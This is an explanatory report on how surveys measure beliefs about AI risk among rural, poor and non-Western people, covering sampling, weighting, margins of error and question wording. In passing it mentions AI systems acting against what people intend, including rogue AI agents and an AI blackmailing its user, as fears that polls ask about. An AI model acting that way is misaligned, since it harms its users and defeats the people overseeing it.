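# How people outside technology hubs form beliefs about AI risk: what surveys show and how to judge them

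## What the surveys measure and whom they mean by the public

People form beliefs about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) whether or not they have used it, and pollsters now record those beliefs in dozens of countries. AI risk means any harm that people expect from AI, from job loss to machines that nobody can switch off. Many of the people who build, fund and study AI work in technology hubs such as the San Francisco Bay Area, Beijing and Bengaluru. Evidence about the beliefs of people outside these hubs comes from polls, studies that follow the same people over time, experiments and long interviews.

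A percentage from this research means little unless the reader knows who the respondents were and which harm they had in mind. Headlines often leave both unclear.

### Three kinds of risk

Everyday harms come from AI that works more or less as its owners intend, as when an employer replaces a clerk or a shop tracks its customers more closely than they would like. Our World in Data (2026) charts how worried working Americans are that automation will reach their own work within their lifetime, a question the polling firm YouGov asks regularly. Other pollsters ask about jobs in general. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the worry has been growing.

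Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as when a criminal clones a relative's voice to ask for money or a hostile government automates its attacks on a power grid. A question only about misuse might read, "How worried are you that criminals or terrorists will use AI to attack this country?" (an invented example). Fraud is an everyday harm to the victim, but somebody commits it on purpose, so one pollster could reasonably classify worry about it as concern about everyday harm and another as concern about misuse.

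Loss of control means harm from AI systems that act against what people intend. The nearest thing to a standard question about it is in Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the belief it describes is weak. The question contains both "could" and "potentially", and a person can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks very unlikely. The question also doesn't isolate loss of control, because a terrorist who designed a plague with AI would threaten human survival too.

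The most quoted figures come from even broader questions. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, leaving respondents to decide which harms to consider. GZERO Media (2026) reported that job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. One person can hold several of these fears. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worries first about job losses, including his own, and imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He then brings up the film *Terminator*. A poll that offered him only "concerned" or "excited" would not distinguish between these worries.

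Survey answers also depend on what respondents understand by "AI". Gallup's researchers interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before writing the questions for a survey of more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) reports that participants mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". People who answer with chatbots in mind are probably not thinking of other AI, such as software that decides on loans.

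### Who lives outside the hubs

The public here means three overlapping groups: rural residents, people on low incomes, and people in low- and middle-income or non-Western countries. A farm labourer in rural Kenya belongs to all three, while a cleaner in San Francisco belongs to one, the low-income group, even if she works near an AI company's offices.

Counting everyone who lives away from a hub would be simpler, but that definition excludes few people. The Bay Area holds roughly 2% of the US population, so any national American poll is already mostly a poll of people who live elsewhere. They include people like a well-paid surgeon in Phoenix who subscribes to three chatbots. A national average therefore gives a rough idea of opinion outside the hubs, but almost no information about what rural or poor Americans in particular think.

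"Non-Western", "poor" and "far from the technology" describe different sets of people, so treating them as one group would be misleading. China and Singapore are non-Western and have technology hubs. Public First classed Singapore as an advanced economy, alongside Germany and the United States. Pew's international reports mainly compare high-income with middle-income countries rather than Western with non-Western ones, using World Bank categories based on national income per head. That puts Japan and Singapore in the same group as France, but not India, even though India has a technology hub in Bengaluru. Exposure to AI does not follow income either. Stanford HAI reports that 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, and that the share passed 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These figures cover only employees,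 which leaves out a great many working people in Nigeria and India, but they are enough to show that "non-Western" does not mean "unfamiliar with AI".

Groups outside technology hubs seem to lean in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that, across 25 countries in 2025, people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But people in rich countries are more concerned than people in poorer ones. An average over "people outside the hubs" would therefore combine worried, less educated people in rich countries with more hopeful people in poorer countries, and would describe neither group.

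In its worldwide survey, Gallup first asks whether a person has heard of AI, and Lau and Nugroho explain that interviewers skip the attitude questions for those who have not. Where awareness is low, a figure for "the public" therefore describes only its better-informed part. Online polls leave out people without internet access.

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI in the US is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between "too quickly" and "too slowly". About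 eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. However, the question about speed does not show what people fear. A respondent can say "too fast" because she fears for her job, objects to a data centre near her house or expects a catastrophe.

A single poll can mislead because of its wording, so Roser compared five, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos. He included only probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

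Pew and Quinnipiac both found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depends largely on the answer options. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Much of the difference comes from Pew's middle answer, as 37% of its respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. A writer could therefore accurately quote Pew to portray the public as frightened, or Quinnipiac to portray it as divided.

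All of this concerns one country. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, tentatively concludes that the US and UK publics may be more concerned than optimistic, and cautions against generalising its findings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth yearly edition of a survey in 32 countries, supports that caution. On average, people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI and more inclined to think that it brings more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more often nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common. Ipsos adds that in many cases the same people feel both, so the two percentages do not describe separate groups.

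Two other international surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports for Pew that people are pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern. In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The two headlines are compatible because Pew's is about employment and Gallup's is about general feelings, and someone can feel positive about AI overall and still expect it to put some of her neighbours out of work. Both surveys found more worry in wealthy or Western countries.

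### What each kind of study can show about causes

None of these figures explains why people believe what they do. How far a study can go towards an explanation depends on its design.

A one-off survey, such as the AP-NORC poll, can show the distribution of opinion at one moment and which traits go with which answers, but it cannot show what produced the answers. Two findings about familiarity illustrate the problem. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that, within countries, people who use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned about AI, which suggests that familiarity reduces worry. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that, between countries, people in wealthy places with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which suggests the opposite. Gallup named this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Both findings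 can be true, since internet use is not AI use, but neither shows that familiarity has any effect. People who are rarely online are older on average, and age might account for their worry. Researchers call this a composition effect, in which two groups differ only because their members differ in age, education or similar traits.

Pollsters can date a change in opinion by asking new samples the same question. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and concern has been flat since, so comparing only the first and last years would wrongly suggest a steady climb. Ipsos also found a sudden change internationally between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, with little afterwards, and connects it with the arrival of ChatGPT.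 The timing fits, but in those months people could try chatbots, read about them and hear experts warn about them, and a yearly average cannot separate the effects of the three.

A panel study questions the same people at two or more times. If people who started using AI in spring were less worried by autumn, and those who did not were unchanged, a researcher knows that the use came first. She can also rule out explanations based on fixed traits, such as year of birth or upbringing, but not those based on other changes in between, such as a new job that both introduced people to AI and made them more optimistic. Panel studies are easily confused with surveys that draw their samples from standing "panels", as those by Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC do. These panels are pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and a single poll of such a pool is still a one-off survey. Annenberg Public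 Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of the same questions, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Tables like these show how the totals changed, but a panel study would have to match each person's answers across the two rounds.

To show causation, researchers need a survey experiment. They randomly split respondents into two halves, show one half a news story about an AI failure and the other a story about something else, and then ask everyone the same question. If 50% of the first half and 42% of the second say they are very worried, the AI story caused the eight-point difference, give or take chance, because the halves were otherwise alike. This shows that the story can change answers given a minute later, but not whether the effect lasts a month or whether people outside the experiment ever see such stories.

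Interviews help show what people mean by their answers. When the Gallup team asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, one Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant was not much worried personally but was worried about people early in their careers. A South African called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company, and also said, "This thing is gonna kill us." Lau and Nugroho describe how such answers led Gallup to replace the either-or question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. Forty-eight interviews cannot show how common any of these views is, and more interviews alone would not fix that. YouGov used an AI interviewer to question more than 1,200 British adults and states that they do not represent the nation, because they had opted in. People also can't reliably say where their opinions came from. Theusch mentions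 *Terminator*, but he might have been just as uneasy if he had never seen it.

### Four candidate explanations

Researchers look for the sources of belief in four places, and each predicts something different.

If direct experience shapes beliefs most, people who use AI or have lost work to it should think differently from neighbours of the same age and schooling, and their views should shift after the experience. They could become less worried after using a helpful chatbot, but not after a layoff. The effect should be stronger on views about everyday harms than about loss of control, because nobody has lived through the kind of disaster in Quinnipiac's question.

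News and fiction could shape the beliefs of people who have never used AI. If so, concern should rise after heavy coverage, even among people whose own use has not changed (media researchers call this agenda-setting), and the angle of a story should affect what its readers fear (framing). Gallup interviewed non-users with considered opinions, including an Indian participant who explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. The participant must have learned this some way other than by using AI, but the source could have been school or a relative rather than a newspaper.

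If trust and party loyalty shape beliefs about AI risk, people should worry more when they distrust whoever is in charge of AI, and they should follow the signals of leaders they support. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called the pace of AI too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. On Pew's question, however, the parties differ by only seven points, 56% to 49%. If people are following party signals, the gap should widen after leaders take opposing positions and be widest on the points they dispute.

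Finally, if expert opinion shapes public beliefs, the public's views should move towards those of experts. This has not happened on employment. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. Experts may have more influence on beliefs about loss of control, now that heads of leading AI companies are calling for a slowdown. But most people hear such warnings through the news and from politicians, so separating the influence of experts from that of the media and politicians requires an experiment that keeps the message the same and changes only the person who delivers it.

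## Reaching rural, poor and offline people

Researchers testing any of these explanations have the most trouble reaching rural, poor and offline people. Survey firms lose some of them at almost every step between defining a population and publishing a result. Statisticians can correct for some of these losses afterwards, but only if interviewers reached at least a few people from the groups they mostly missed.

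### The population and the list

Much of the evidence from poor countries comes from the World Poll, which Gallup runs in about 140 countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) explains how the poll works. Every two years the foundation, a British safety charity, adds its own questions to Gallup's poll under the name World Risk Poll, and the 2021 questions covered AI. Gallup added its own AI questions, which Lau and Nugroho describe, to the 2026 World Poll.

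Gallup surveys civilians aged 15 and over who live outside institutions, while Pew and Ipsos start at 18. Interviewers skip dormitories, barracks and rooming houses, which excludes labourers who live in works dormitories. Gallup also leaves out places that are too dangerous or too remote, which can include any that interviewers could reach only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. In 2025 the omitted areas held about 30% of the population in Ethiopia, 29% in Somalia, 23% in Mali and in Chad, and 7% in Nigeria, mostly because of insecurity. In Senegal the figure was 20%, chiefly because Gallup dropped villages and neighbourhoods with fewer than 50 households. Gallup's results for Ethiopia therefore cover only about 70% of the population, and many of the people left out live in the countryside.

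Next the firm needs a source to draw people from, called a sampling frame. If the frame covers everyone and the firm picks from it at random, the result is a probability sample, and the firm can calculate the likely size of chance errors. Pew Research Center recruits Americans from a Postal Service list of addresses that covers between 90% and 98% of the population. Many poor countries have no such list, so Gallup picks 100 to 125 places, favouring larger ones where population figures exist, and sends an interviewer to a fixed starting point in each. She turns right, tries every third household and lists everyone there aged 15 or over. A handheld computer chooses one of them, and if that person refuses, she may not interview a relative instead. Without this rule the sample would include too many people who happen to be at home or who usually speak for the family.

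### In person, by telephone or online

Interviewers who knock on doors reach people without phones, and they also get more people to answer. In 2025 the median response rate was 73% in Southern Africa and 72% in Eastern Africa, where Gallup worked almost entirely face to face, and 3% in Northern and Western Europe, where it telephoned. Even face to face, more than a quarter of the people Gallup approached in the two African regions typically did not respond. In most countries there, Gallup loses more people this way than by leaving out districts. A poll with a 3% response rate can still be accurate, but not if the other 97% hold different views of AI, and the poll cannot show whether they do.

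Readers of American polls can easily overlook how few people respond. Pew Research Center puts the overall response rate for its March 2025 survey at 3%, although 89% of the panel members it invited completed the survey. Only 11% of the people it approached had answered the original recruitment survey, 73% of those had agreed to join the panel, and 35% of the joiners were still active.

The 2021 World Risk Poll included questions about AI. Because of Covid-19, Gallup interviewed people by phone in 69 of the 121 countries, including 36 where it had interviewed in person in 2019. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022) warns that some groups in those 36 countries probably became much harder to reach. Gallup generally switched to phones only where they were common, and it still interviewed in person in most of sub-Saharan Africa, so the switch probably reduced coverage more in the Philippines than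 in Kenya.

Online polls exclude far more people. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports that 22% of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous 30 days. Worldwide, the share was 38% among people with no more than primary education and 94% among those who had studied beyond secondary school. Among women in Southern Asia with primary education or less, it was 10%. More people are online now, but the 2021 figures may have been too high because Gallup couldn't call people without phones, who were probably not online either.

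Another weakness of most international online polls is that they use opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys. Polling firms fill quotas from these pools, such as a set number of women over 50, but nobody knows what chance a given person had of being in the pool. For a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) recruited roughly 1,000 adults per country outside the United States from its own panels, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which means recruiting people while they browse other websites. Ipsos says that this approach "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense". In the United States it used its KnowledgePanel, whose members answer online but come from a probability sample. A chart of this survey's results for Nigeria and the United States therefore compares Nigerian internet users who take polls with a cross-section of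 American adults.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG also surveyed people online, reaching 48,340 in 47 countries. They found that more than 80% of employees in Nigeria use AI at work, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cautions that their Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Even Gallup used an opt-in panel in China in 2023 and 2025. Its global figures weight each country by population, and China has nearly a fifth of the world's adults, so the method used there can affect those figures considerably.

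| Survey | Respondents | Method | Clearest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll 2021 (Lloyd's Register Foundation) | 125,911 in 121 countries | Probability samples, 69 countries by telephone and 52 in person | People without phones in countries that switched to calls; conflict areas |
| Spring 2025 survey (Pew Research Center) | 28,333 in 24 countries, plus a US panel | Probability samples, 13 countries by telephone, 10 in person, Australia and the US from recruited panels | The poorest countries: all 25 are high- or middle-income |
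| Survey for Google, 2026 (Ipsos) | About 1,000 in each of 21 countries | Online, opt-in everywhere except the US | Everyone offline outside the US |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 48,340 in 47 countries | Online | Everyone offline; in Nigeria, also many rural and less educated people |

### Small groups and languages

A random national sample contains rural people roughly in proportion to their numbers, which is often too few to describe them reliably. Suppose 180 of 1,000 respondents are rural. If the survey were repeated many times, 95% of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. For a simple random sample, that margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. With n at 180 and p at 50%, which gives the widest margin, it is 7.3 points. If half of the rural respondents call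 AI dangerous, the true share could easily be 44% or 56%.

The usual remedy is to oversample, which means interviewing more members of a small group than its share of the population warrants, then giving their answers less weight in the national total. Pew Research Center (2026) oversampled Asian Americans in its survey of 5,119 adults about AI, but it does not report oversampling rural people.

The American Communities Project's *American Fragmentation Initiative Report* (2025) is based on a survey designed to cover all 15 types into which the project sorts American counties. In August and September 2025, the project surveyed 5,489 people, with at least 300 in each type. A proportional sample of that size would have included only a handful of people from Aging Farmlands, which are very thinly populated. The project surveyed people in 13 of the types online through the KnowledgePanel. In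 Aging Farmlands and Native American Lands, interviewers dialled random telephone numbers and spoke to 300 people in each, probably because the panel had too few members there. The margin of error for 300 respondents is 5.7 percentage points before any adjustment.

This design makes the types harder to compare. People in two of the 15 types spoke to an interviewer by telephone while everyone else answered on a screen, and respondents tend to give more positive answers to a live person. When the project asked people how hopeful they were about their own future, these two types had the highest figures, with 90% hopeful in Native American Lands and 88% in Aging Farmlands. People there may really be more hopeful, but the survey can't separate the effect of place from the effect of the telephone interview. The same doubt applies to any other difference between these two types and the other 13,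 including their views on AI.

Telephone interviewers for the American Communities Project also worked only in English, whereas people online could choose Spanish. Language is a bigger obstacle elsewhere. The 2025 World Risk Poll was available in more than 130 languages, and interviewers in Nigeria could use five, but in Pakistan they had only Urdu, which most Pakistanis learn as a second language. In Kuwait, Gallup interviewed non-Arab residents only if they spoke Arabic, English, Bengali or Hindi. This excluded people such as Nepali cleaners who speak none of these languages, and national averages already obscure low-paid groups like theirs.

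### What weighting can repair

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If people without secondary education make up 40% of adults but only 20% of respondents, each of them counts twice. This works to the extent that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Gallup typically weights by gender and age, and adds education or social status only where it has reliable population figures, so the correction is likely to be weakest where those figures are poorest. Pew Research Center weights its American panel on more traits, including how often people go online, which is possible because the panel includes people who rarely use the internet and some members answer by telephone.

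An online poll can't make up for missing offline people by giving their answers more weight, because it has none of their answers. Suppose 60% of a country's adults are online, and 70% of those online expect AI to help people in their country, compared with 35% of those offline. An online poll will report about 70%, however many people answer it. The true figure is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35, or 56%.

Suppose the pollsters weight their sample by age because it is too young. Half the country's adults are under 40, and 80% of them are online, compared with 40% of older adults, so two-thirds of the respondents are young. Among people online, 75% of the younger group and 60% of the older group expect AI to help. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the result from 70% to 67.5%, which is still 11.5 points too high, because the weighting uses older people who are online to represent older people who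 aren't.

The error before weighting is the share of people missed multiplied by the gap in opinion between them and the people reached, here 0.4 × 35, or 14 points. Doing more interviews the same way would not reduce it. The same calculation applies to districts that interviewers never visited. If Ethiopians in the omitted 30% differed from the rest by 20 points on some question, the national figure would be off by 6 points, more than the 4.2-point margin of error that Lloyd's Register Foundation gives for Ethiopia.

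*How Africans Are Embracing AI*, an article on the website Africa.com, reports a survey whose sample was far from representative of the continent. Under the heading "Africans See AI as a Force for Good", it says that 78% of 1,261 respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on Africa. Of all respondents, 94% had a degree, 94% had heard or read a lot about AI and 79% had used ChatGPT. When Pew Research Center interviewed adults face to face in 2025, 17% in Nigeria and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI. Those two countries supplied 35% of Africa.com's sample. Africa.com concedes that its respondents are not the average "man on the street", but it wrongly claims that their education mirrors that of Pew's American respondents. Pew weights by education, and most American adults have no bachelor's degree. Weighting could not fix Africa.com's sample, because only about 75 respondents lacked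 a degree and they would have to represent the overwhelming majority of Africans. The results may still be useful as evidence about well-educated Africans who follow AI.

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, the differences between countries held after the researchers controlled for age and education, as Stanford HAI notes. This rules out the simplest effect of sample makeup, in which Nigeria looks keen on AI only because its respondents were young graduates. But controlling for education compares graduates who are online in one country with graduates who are online in another, so it adds no information about Nigerians who are offline.

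### What weighting costs

Chance affects a survey result more when the result depends on a few people whose answers each count several times. The design effect measures this by dividing the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual design by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. In the 2025 World Risk Poll, the part of the design effect that comes from weighting ranged from 1.14 in Libya to 2.36 in Cyprus.

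The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. For the 180 rural respondents, a design effect of 1.68 raises it from 7.3 points to about 9.5, as if only 107 people had answered. If the same design effect applies to the other 820 respondents, the margin on the difference between the two groups is about 10.5 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a poll result in which rural people are eight points more worried than everyone else.

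Door-to-door surveys have a second design effect, because people in the same village tend to resemble each other more than strangers do. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives an example with ten interviews per place and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' answers, which makes the design effect 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Its published margins of error for each country leave out this effect. Nigeria's is 4.5 points, but would be about 6.3 with clustering that strong.

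The usual formula for the margin of error assumes random selection, so it doesn't apply to opt-in samples. The foundation says that the intervals for such samples are not conventional margins of error, yet its table lists a margin of 2.4 points for China's opt-in panel, among the smallest of any country. A reader who judged quality by that column would rank the panel above nearly all of the probability samples. To check a claim about rural or poor people, it is better to look in the methods note for how many of them took part and how interviewers contacted them.

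### Which publics researchers have studied

Academic research also has gaps in coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of them, about three times as many as Germany (9.6%) or Britain (9.2%). China accounted for 8.4%, Japan and Australia for 6.0% each, and South Korea and India for 5.6% each. Another 10.4% compared several countries. None of the eight countries named here is in Africa or Latin America, and the poorest of them is India, with about 14 studies.

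The search method may account for some of the imbalance. Biały and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Crossref for English phrases, then followed up the references, so they would rarely have found a study published only in Portuguese or Indonesian. Nearly 60% of the papers relied on surveys, and 8.4% on interviews. The reviewers were surprised to find hardly any empirical work on artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Fears about loss of control often concern such systems, so academic research on those fears is thin even for Americans.

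## Wording questions about AI

The wording of a poll question about AI can double a headline figure, even if the sample is perfect. The first difficulty is what to call the subject.

### What people take "AI" to mean

In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots or science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models, the kind of software that runs chatbots (6%). Another 4% named technology in general, 3% named search engines, and 4% expressed a negative view of AI. Nearly four in ten gave rarer answers or none. When a pollster just says "AI", then, one respondent may be judging ChatGPT and another a robot from science fiction. Because Pew had never asked this before, nobody can tell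 from its figures how much of the rise in concern after 2022 came from people changing their minds about AI and how much came from the word taking on a new meaning.

Some pollsters define AI before asking about it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac's interviewers described it as technology that lets computers do work people usually do, and gave writing, making pictures and reaching decisions as examples. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the full question. A definition gives everyone the same starting point, but this one may also make them think of job losses before the interviewer mentions employment.

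Pew's longest series on awareness of AI shows how small changes in wording can make a trend harder to interpret. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI was 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The growth up to 2025 is clear, but the apparent halt in 2026 is less certain because Pew dropped a short introduction to the question that year, which could have hidden a further rise or a small fall. Category labels can also be misleading. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center put 76% of Americans in its "high" category for exposure to news or talk of AI, but that category includes people who had heard "a moderate amount". Without them, the figure is 43%.

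Hearing a lot about AI is different from knowing how it works. In July 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project by researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern universities, asked 5,154 adults whether they understood the basics of AI, then had them judge the accuracy of 12 statements about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% said they understood the basics, up from 50% in late 2024, but the average score was 48%. Random guessing between accurate and inaccurate would average 50%, though if respondents could also answer "don't know", 48% is somewhat better than guessing. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%.

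Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. The figures fit that explanation, but it is also possible that people who already feel at ease with technology are the first to use AI daily. The sample came from an online panel of volunteers, so it probably overstates how much the public as a whole claims to know.

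### Offering a middle answer

Many people expect AI to do both good and harm. Few of a pollster's choices affect the results more than whether to offer that as an answer.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good than harm and 13% gave no opinion. Annenberg asked a similar question in June and July, offered "equal" as an answer, and found 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal and 8% not sure.

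Negative answers lead positive ones by similar margins in the two polls, 19 points in Quinnipiac's (53% to 34%) and 21 in Annenberg's (39% to 18%). But the ratio of negative to positive answers is about 1.6 in Quinnipiac's poll and 2.2 in Annenberg's, which makes Annenberg's respondents seem much gloomier. A middle answer can produce this pattern by itself. If it draws equal numbers from both sides, the lead stays the same, but the smaller side loses a larger share of its support, so the ratio rises. Compared with Quinnipiac's poll, Annenberg's has 14 points fewer negative answers and 16 points fewer positive ones.

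The two polls differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives without specifying a period, whereas Annenberg asked about the United States over the next 10 years. Quinnipiac polled by telephone and Annenberg online. The polls were at least two months apart, and Quinnipiac's followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents, AI systems that act on their own in ways their makers did not intend. Any of these differences could have affected the answers, and some could have offset each other.

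The same arithmetic explains only part of the nearly six-to-one ratio on Pew's question about concern and excitement. Splitting the middle 37% evenly between the two sides would give 70.5% to 27.5%, a ratio of 2.6, still well above Quinnipiac's 1.6. The rest probably comes from the word "excited". A farmer who thinks AI will do slightly more good than harm has no particular reason to be excited about it. Answer order matters less here because Pew Research Center (2026) randomly swaps the first two answers and always puts the middle one last.

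Two YouGov polls taken within a month of each other used different answer labels and found very different shares of Americans positive about AI. In a poll with The Economist on March 6–9, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly positive, equally positive and negative, or mostly or entirely negative, and 47% chose a negative answer and 16% a positive one. In another poll, which began on March 31, YouGov (2026) replaced "entirely" and "mostly" with "very" and "somewhat", and made the middle answer "neither positive nor negative". This time 46% were negative and 31% positive. Positive views are unlikely to have risen by 15 points in three weeks while negative views barely changed. "Somewhat positive" is easier to agree with than "mostly positive", but by the same logic "somewhat negative" should have raised the negative total. Question order may also have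 played a part, because the later poll began by asking people to pick from a list of feelings that included "hopeful" and "impressed".

*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the American polling firm Civiqs, shows a similar gap between two questions in the same survey. In August 2025, 44% called AI generally a bad thing and 35% a good thing, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Asked about its effect on the world, 49% said negative and 18% positive, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

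| Poll (US adults) | Subject | Middle answer | Negative | Positive | Ratio | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Effects on society | Neither, 17% | 46% | 31% | 1.5 | 15 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Harm or good in daily life | None | 53% | 34% | 1.6 | 19 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Impact on the US over 10 years | Equal, 35% | 39% | 18% | 2.2 | 21 |
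| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on society over 20 years | Equal, 31% | 40% | 16% | 2.5 | 24 |
| YouGov, early March 2026 | Effects on society | Equal, 27% | 47% | 16% | 2.9 | 31 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concerned or excited | Equal, 37% | 52% | 9% | 5.8 | 43 |

All six polls in the table have more negative than positive answers, so the claim that Americans lean negative holds for every wording. The ratio of pessimists to optimists varies with the wording, so a figure for it is meaningful only alongside the question asked.

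### Offering "not sure"

Telephone interviewers often accept "don't know" without offering it, while online pollsters usually have to decide whether to show it as an option. Quinnipiac and YouGov asked about AI's effect on jobs within two weeks of each other in spring 2026. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 7% expected an increase and 18% expected little difference, which leaves about 5% without an answer. YouGov listed "not sure", and 18% chose it, while 64% expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 11% no effect. If the listed option caused the difference, it mostly drew people who would otherwise have said "fewer" or "no change", since the share expecting an increase was the same in both polls. People expecting fewer jobs still outnumbered those expecting more by about nine or ten to one in both polls.

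People with little experience of AI choose "not sure" more often. On Annenberg's question about the next 10 years, 15% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users. A pollster who excludes "not sure" answers from the percentages therefore drops a larger share of people with little AI experience, and one who doesn't offer the option pushes them to give an opinion they may not have.

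### Naming the harm

Pollsters can ask people what worries them, or suggest a worry and ask whether they share it. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress had a polling firm ask 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

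The question, like Quinnipiac's on human survival, asked only what *could* happen, so "yes" was an easy answer. It also combined two kinds of risk, since weapons are a case of misuse, while blackmail could come from a criminal or from an AI system acting against its user. And it named both dangers, so respondents didn't have to think of them themselves. Both this survey and one by Civiqs found that about two-thirds of Americans see some danger in AI, but only the Civiqs survey gives an idea of what those people have in mind, because it let people who considered AI unsafe explain why in their own words. The main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate information.

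When pollsters ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, some agree with almost anything. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome. Majorities also agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should not be crossed (59.4%) and that it would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits (65.9%).

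The Wisconsin researchers asked about a narrower subject, AI in science and technology, which also seems to have made people more hopeful. 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% that it would make life worse, while the balance was the other way in every poll in the table. Mentioning science may lead people to think of new medicines rather than chatbots.

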